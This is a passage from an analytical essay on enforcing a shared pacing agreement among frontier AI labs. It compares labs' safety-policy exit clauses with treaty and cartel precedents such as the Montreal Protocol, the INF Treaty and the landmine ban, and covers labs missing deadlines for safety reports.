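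A proportionate response still has to leave the cheater worse off than if it had complied. If a lab secretly trains for three extra months and the others then do the same, their relative positions return to what they were. The cheater loses only from the added danger, so l is small and the deterrence threshold is close to 100%. With six labs and a 34% detection probability, the penalty has to leave the cheater worse off than complying by about 1.9 times what it would have gained undetected. Making it delete the forbidden model would remove the gain, and the further loss would have to come from fines, delays or lost business.

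The labs could combine the two approaches by penalising each violator individually and suspending the agreement only if inspectors confirmed three violations in a year. If each lab had a 5% chance of a false finding each year, the labs would suspend the agreement by mistake in 0.2% of years with six labs and 3% with 14. In the threshold model, the rule would also stop labs from leaving after only one or two exits, provided they trusted the individual penalties enough to wait. They might not, because labs may be reluctant to punish one another.

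### The exit clauses that labs have written

Frontier labs publish policies on the safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. Some include conditions for relaxing those safeguards, a rare view of labs' thresholds. The most detailed conditions are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025. Companies revise their policies often, so the table dates each rule.

| Lab and date | Rule | What is enough to trigger it |
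|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May adjust its safeguards if a rival develops or releases a dangerous system without "comparable safeguards" | Confirmed evidence of what the rival did |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Adoption of its protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" | Other labs' failure to adopt them |
| Meta, February 2025 | Stops development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and the risk cannot be reduced | A rival's progress, if its model makes Meta's no longer unique |
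| xAI, August 2025 | May release a risky model if the expected benefits are greater | Its own judgement about the model |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | May lower its safeguards if a rival is "on track to imminently pass" a danger level without equivalent protection | A rival's progress and weak safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No longer promises to pause on its own | A rival's progress, if Anthropic is no longer ahead |

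None of these rules requires proof that a rival broke an agreement, since there was no agreement to break. OpenAI's comes closest, because it requires OpenAI to "rigorously confirm" what the rival did. A trigger based on progress is much easier to set off. Two labs could each observe that the other was about to reach a dangerous level, and both could relax their safeguards before either had done anything wrong.

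OpenAI's rule also has a low threshold in Granovetter's sense, because a single rival can trigger it by releasing a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. If each rival has an independent 10% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 10% with one rival, 41% with five and 75% with 13. The rival doesn't have to belong to any agreement, so a release by a developer that never signed could loosen the obligations of one that did.

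Other conditions limit how far OpenAI could go. It has to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". If every lab followed that last condition, safeguards could sink towards the original violator's level but never reach it. The condition on overall risk becomes weaker when many labs use it. Suppose each lab considers a 10% increase too small to matter. If labs relaxed their safeguards one after another, the total risk would rise by 61% after five labs and more than triple after 13.

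Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared. OpenAI has since said it is rewriting the whole framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the decision to models approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. OpenAI was still using the framework in September, when *Path to Astra* classified its Astra model as the first with critical hacking abilities.

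OpenAI has also held back without waiting for anyone else. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, and says that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. This shows that a lab with a conditional policy won't necessarily use every excuse to speed up. But OpenAI had its own reasons for caution after the recent Hugging Face incident, so the pause doesn't show how it would react to a rival's cheating.

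Anthropic moved in the opposite direction in February 2026, when it revised its policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It had previously promised not to train or release more dangerous models unless adequate safeguards were ready. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that such commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. According to Time, Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

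A rule of that kind gets weaker as more labs reach the frontier. Only one lab can lead, and if it slows down, the next lab catches up and the reason to wait disappears. The leader could delay for a long time if its only rival were a year behind, but hardly at all if there were six labs a month apart. Even if all six had the same rule, the other five would have no obligation to wait.

By November, Amodei was arguing for a slowdown, though he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. If Anthropic ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely, he wrote, "we would stop". He also described a cascade in the opposite direction, which he calls a race to the top. Anthropic adopts a safety practice, recruits mention it when they turn down other companies, and those companies become more interested in it. In threshold terms, Anthropic volunteers to go first, and each company that follows makes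 the next more likely to join. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example leads rivals to race towards superintelligence as well, and that even the best current practices are inadequate.

### Replacing separate clauses with a joint one

The "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that Bores and other state legislators requested on September 3, 2026, would give the labs a way to stop waiting for each other. The legislators wanted the labs to establish it immediately and to keep working together until progress on safety had clearly overtaken the race for capabilities. They presented it as a stopgap, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, and did not want it to replace legislation. They left the labs to set the terms, including what should happen if one of them broke the framework.

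OpenAI made a related proposal on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of agreed capability levels, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI argued that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground, whereas shared rules would let each lab know what its rivals had to do. It did not specify where the first level should be or how a lab would pass the check.

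Shared levels alone would not prevent a cascade of exits. If each lab signed the framework but kept its own exit clause, the most nervous signatory could still leave after one unconfirmed report, and others might follow. The labs would need to agree on who decides that a violation has occurred, how many violations justify suspension, and what a lab must do to return. They would also have to decide whether the actions of a developer outside the framework can trigger suspension. If they can, the agreement will last only as long as outside developers show restraint.

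## What happened in other agreements when one party was caught?

Governments have faced these choices in treaties for about a century. In two of the cases below, a member was accused of breaking the rules or of failing to stop its companies from breaking them. In the other two, members reacted to a country outside the agreement.

| Agreement | Parties | Who raised the alarm | How they identified the country responsible | What the others did | Outcome |
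|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 2018 | 197 | Atmospheric scientists | Monitoring stations nearby and undercover purchases | Demanded an investigation | Nobody left |
| Second London Naval Treaty, 1938 | 3 original signatories | The signatories' governments | Japan refused to disclose the size of its ships | Raised their own limits together | Lasted until war in 1939 |
| INF Treaty, 2014–2019 | 2 | The United States | American intelligence | The United States withdrew | Ended |
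| Landmine ban, 2025 | About 165 | Nobody, as no member's violation was at issue | Russia had never joined | Five members left | Continued without them |

### A banned gas in the atmosphere

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers used in insulating foam. The protocol's parties agreed to end production of CFC-11 by 2010, and the production they reported had been close to zero since 2006.

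Old foam still leaks CFC-11, so scientists expected emissions to decline slowly. Instead, they rose from an average of 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016, according to *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018). The estimated increase was 13,000 tonnes, plus or minus 5,000, and changes in atmospheric circulation could account for as much as half of it.

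The concentration of CFC-11 was falling half as fast as before, and the difference between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%, which pointed to a northern source. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, autumn air samples with more CFC-11 now contained more of other industrial gases too, many of them from eastern Asia. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making the gas again without reporting it.

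Like the single alarm in the earlier models, these measurements could show that someone had cheated but not who. Whether they detected cheating depended on the total amount, regardless of how many countries had signed. If 13 countries had each cheated by 1,000 tonnes, the total would have shown the same rise, but a single country cheating by 1,000 tonnes would have gone unnoticed.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a nonprofit, used other methods to look for the source. It bought and tested chemicals from Chinese suppliers and found CFC-11 in the mixtures used for foam. The agency's *Montreal Protocol takes steps to crack down on illegal ozone-killer CFCs* describes illegal production for China's foam industry as the likely root cause. The agency suspected manufacturers had gone back to CFC-11 because a legal substitute had become expensive.

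The following year, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced at least 40 to 60% of the global increase to eastern China. NOAA (2021), the US agency that runs one of the main monitoring networks, names Shandong and Hebei as the main provinces responsible. Nobody has traced the rest, partly because much of Asia, Africa and South America has few monitoring stations.

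### Why nobody left the Montreal Protocol

*China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) describes the parties' July 2018 meeting. Samoa warned that small islands' efforts would be wasted if the big producers weren't complying. Japan said it might struggle to keep paying as much into the fund that helps developing countries replace these chemicals. China's delegation denounced the nonprofit's report as baseless but praised the scientific paper and suggested that scientists could alert the countries concerned before publishing.

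China then inspected 1,172 companies between August and October 2018. Inspectors found CFC-11 in products from ten of them and discovered two illegal production sites with 29.9 tonnes of the gas, equal to about 0.2% of the annual increase in emissions.

Global CFC-11 emissions still fell by 18,000 tonnes, or 26%, between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021, *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*). The decline may have started around the middle of 2018, soon after the first paper came out. Eastern China accounted for about 60% of the decline, give or take 30 percentage points. Emissions there fell to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, no higher than before 2013 (Park and colleagues, 2021, *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*).

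If the inspectors reported most of what they found, many producers must have stopped before anyone caught them. This is some of the best real-world evidence that a higher risk of detection deters violations. But China also threatened prosecutions and set up a hotline that paid informants, so the effect of that higher risk can't be separated from the effect of a larger loss if caught.

The other parties had little reason to leave. Most of their industries had already switched to substitutes, the treaty restricts trade in these chemicals with countries outside it, and developing countries that left would have lost access to the fund. The violators also appeared to be small companies, so China could correct the violation without admitting that its government had cheated. A frontier lab that trained a forbidden model would struggle to blame a small company.

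Yang notes that China avoided any formal attribution or penalty. The parties have since budgeted $400,000 to assess sites for new monitoring stations, and in 2024 China raised its own penalties for companies.

Countries' reports also omit between 75% and 89% of estimated emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas covered by the treaty, according to IISD, a think tank that follows the negotiations. IISD adds that scientists attribute part of the unreported amount to China. In November 2025 the parties were still discussing differences between measured and reported emissions of such gases, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). The treaty survived its first known large violation, but it remained unclear whether countries could rely on one another's reports.

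### The naval escalator clause

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the smaller warships of the United States, Britain and Japan. Its escalator clause let a member exceed its limits if a country outside the treaty built enough ships to threaten that member. The member first had to tell the others how large an increase it needed, and they could then increase their own fleets in proportion.

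Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of talks on a replacement. The United States, Britain and France signed the Second London Naval Treaty that March. It capped battleships at 35,000 tons and had an escalator clause of its own.

In February 1938, after reports that Japan was building bigger ships, the three governments asked it for an assurance that it was not. Japan refused. The governments invoked the clause on March 31 and agreed on a new cap of 45,000 tons on June 30.

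The three treaty powers had no proof that Japan was building an oversized battleship, and their guess at its size was too low. Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, in November 1937 and was hiding its size. The escalator clause let the three powers respond to a suspicion without abandoning every limit, but the new cap was still far below the size of the ship they were worried about. The treaty then lasted little more than a year before war broke out.

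An actual violation by a member drew less of a reaction. In 1936 an explosion damaged the Italian cruiser *Gorizia*, which had to dock at Gibraltar, a British base. The British could see there that the ship was well above the 10,000-ton limit for cruisers, but they seem to have made no public issue of it. Discovery may have had little deterrent value if a country in Italy's position could expect that response.

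### Two parties and one missile

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, so each side then had to rely largely on its own intelligence.

In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. American officials later said the tests had begun in 2008. Russia denied the accusation. When the United States identified the missile as the 9M729, Russia said its range was under 500 kilometres and made its own accusations about American missile-defence launchers in Europe.

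The United States tried for more than four years to bring Russia back into compliance with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. In February 2019 it suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and Russia suspended its own obligations the next day. The treaty ended on August 2. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched missile of a type the treaty had banned.

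This case is the closest of the four to Gan's two-country example, in which the only penalty for cheating is that the other side resumes the race. The threat was credible, since the United States eventually carried it out, but it did not deter or reverse the alleged violation. Russia may have valued the missile more than the treaty, or expected that it could deny the evidence for years.

American officials also complained that the treaty did not restrain China, which was building many missiles of this kind. The accusation against Russia gave the United States a reason to leave, and China's absence from the treaty made leaving more attractive.

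### Five exits from the landmine ban

The 1997 landmine ban had about 165 parties when Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced in March 2025 that they intended to leave. Finland followed two weeks later. By August all five had given formal notice, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. They cited the threat from Russia, which had never joined and was using mines extensively in Ukraine.

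Eight parties shared a land border with Russia. Five of them left, and Ukraine, which was fighting Russia, announced that it was suspending the treaty. Norway and Belarus, a Russian ally, stayed. None of the roughly 157 other parties left in 2025.

All five countries faced the same threat, so they might have left even if none of their neighbours had. The fact that Finland left shortly after the others therefore doesn't show that one withdrawal led to the next. Norway also borders Russia and faced a similar choice, but it stayed, so such a border was not enough to make a country leave.

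In 2013 Yemen, a member of the mine ban treaty, admitted that the treaty had been violated on its territory two years earlier, when forces there laid mines during an uprising. No other country left the treaty as a result. The mines in Yemen posed no danger to Finland, for example. Similarly, a lab might care less about a distant member's proven violation than about a lawful move by its closest rival outside the agreement.

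### How cartels treat their cheats

Treaties are too few and too different for averages to mean much. The economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow studied a larger set of agreements between competitors in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010), which examines 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of seven.

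Almost 80% of the cartels in the sample ended when competition authorities intervened. Cheating was the main cause in only six cases, and even those cartels had lasted 7.7 years on average. But those six were nearly half of the 13 or 14 cartels, about one-sixth of the sample, that broke up before any authority stepped in. In many other cartels, members cheated for years without destroying the agreement.

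An earlier survey, *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), found a wider range. Cheating ended fewer than 10% of the cartel episodes that researchers had studied in depth. In studies that compared many international cartels, cheating and disagreement together ended between 24% and 59%. These figures are higher partly because they include quarrels over how to share the market.

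Members of these agreements often ignored a cheater or quietly matched its cheating. In the American sugar cartel, an accused company could argue its innocence before an industry institute that acted as a kind of court. Outside the South, the cartel's members didn't start a price war over violations.

A third of the 81 cartels also planned for deviations in advance, with rules for compensating members that sold less than their share. In the vitamin A cartel, a producer that ended the year well over its quota had to buy vitamins from the others. Cartels with such rules were significantly less likely to collapse on their own.

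Only 19% of the cartels punished a member, for example by cutting prices or refusing to supply it, and these cartels were significantly more likely to collapse. The punishment didn't necessarily cause the collapse, since Levenstein and Suslow think cartels that resort to it often have deeper disagreements about how to divide the market. The threat of retaliation was nearly universal, so the 19% are the cases where the threat had already failed.

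Labs could copy the compensation rules for small overruns. If a lab used 10% more computing power than its limit in one quarter, it could use 10% less in the next. But a lab would keep what it learned from a forbidden training run, so the rules would work better for accidental overruns than for a secret project.

### What the number of cartel members predicted

The 81 cartels had 7.4 members on average and ranged from two to 35. The number of members had no significant effect on how likely a cartel was to break up, either on its own or through the authorities. Levenstein and Suslow say every earlier study comparing many cartels had also found no effect on breakup.

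Their 2006 survey reports mixed results on cartel size and duration. In one American sample, 52% of cartels with up to ten members lasted at least six years, compared with 64% of larger ones. Another study found that cartels with more members had shorter lives, but the result was not statistically significant.

These results don't contradict the experiments in which groups of four or more struggled to collude, since real companies choose their partners. Large cartels also tended to have help from an industry association, which was involved in every case study with many participants. Among the 81 cartels, those that relied on an association were less likely to collapse on their own. They were also more likely to be caught, because associations leave records.

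Encouragingly for labs, good organisation may offset the effect of having many members. Labs would not need to hide a safety agreement from the authorities, so they could use a central body without the disadvantage that cartels face.

### When AI labs missed their own deadlines

No limit on AI development exists, so no lab has yet been caught secretly breaking one. But critics have accused several labs of breaking promises about safety reports and procedures.

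Most of these promises date from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Four more joined later. In March 2025, METR counted published policies from 12 companies, so much of the group had missed the deadline. Google and OpenAI had also told the White House in 2023 that they would publish reports on all significant new models.

| Lab | Alleged breach | Who objected | How the lab responded |
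|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report | Journalists, and later 60 British politicians | Called the release experimental and published a report after three weeks |
| OpenAI | Released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report | Journalists | Said that the model was not at the frontier, so needed no separate report |
| xAI | Missed its own deadline of May 2025 for a final safety framework | The Midas Project, a watchdog group | Published one in August |
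| xAI | Released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report | Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic | Published one in August |
| OpenAI | Released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 without safeguards that its framework seemed to require | The Midas Project | Denied any breach and said the wording was ambiguous |

The last case is the most serious because SB 53 legally binds large developers to their own frameworks. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex a high risk for cyberattacks, and the Midas Project argued that the company's framework therefore called for safeguards against the model acting on its own aims. OpenAI told Fortune that those safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it had no evidence this one could. The company said it was confident it had complied with the law. The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

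The Midas Project made the accusation within a week of the release because the model's safety report and the framework were both public and easy to compare. A missing report is even easier to notice. These cases therefore provide almost no evidence about p for a secret training run, but they show that outsiders can catch a breach quickly when a rule requires labs to publish something.

The watchdog also had no obvious difficulty keeping track of several labs. Each extra lab adds one more set of documents to read, which reduces scrutiny per lab much less than if inspectors had to visit. But the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about what a sentence meant, and vague promises give a lab a defence even when everyone can see what it did.

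### How rivals reacted

Competitors spoke up most clearly about xAI's Grok 4. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's approach "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it reckless. Both posted on social media in their own names, and their companies announced no joint response. Accusing xAI carried little risk because anyone could check the claim.

No lab publicly cited another lab's missing report as a reason to stop publishing its own. There is also no good evidence that the criticism made rivals more careful. Google published a report for Gemini 3 when it launched the model in November 2025, but it may have done so because of the complaints about its earlier release, or because it had more time.

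The late reports could still mean that laxity was spreading between labs. Within about four months, Google, OpenAI and xAI all released models without a report. They may have followed one another's example, but all three were also rushing to release new models, which could have delayed their reports independently. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because its competitors were making progress, not because their reports were late.

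Little was at stake for rivals in any of these cases. A competitor that publishes its report three weeks late gains some staff time and perhaps an earlier release. A lab that discovered a rival's secret six-month lead would have a much stronger reason to respond, and possibly to leave the agreement.

### Speed, missing cases and the number of parties

Detection in the treaty cases was slow by the standards of AI. CFC-11 emissions began to rise after 2012, and scientists published the evidence in May 2018, more than five years later. The United States publicly accused Russia about six years after the missile tests began, by its own estimate. Both discoveries would have come too late to count towards p in Gan's example, which allows at most 12 months. The delay was tolerable for the ozone layer because a few extra years of emissions did limited and gradual damage.

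The record also leaves out violations that nobody found. The new CFC-11 was discovered because producers released thousands of tonnes of it, and every cartel in the sample of 81 had lost a case. Suppose ten members cheat on each of two treaties, and inspectors catch eight under the first and two under the second. A historian would find four times as many scandals under the first treaty, although its inspectors did a better job. The record also omits the successes of deterrence, when a government didn't cheat because it feared discovery.

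The table isn't enough to conclude that large agreements survive and two-party agreements don't, because a two-party agreement ends by definition when one party leaves, while the landmine ban could lose five members and keep about 160. The four treaties also differ in what they limited, how much their members feared one another and whether anyone could inspect.

A better comparison is New START, a treaty limiting the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. The two countries extended it for five years in February 2021, 18 months after the INF Treaty ended. Both treaties had the same two parties, so the number of parties doesn't explain why only one survived. Inspections might explain it, since New START allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year and the INF Treaty had allowed none since 2001. But the United States also had a new president by the time of the extension,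 and the two treaties covered different weapons.
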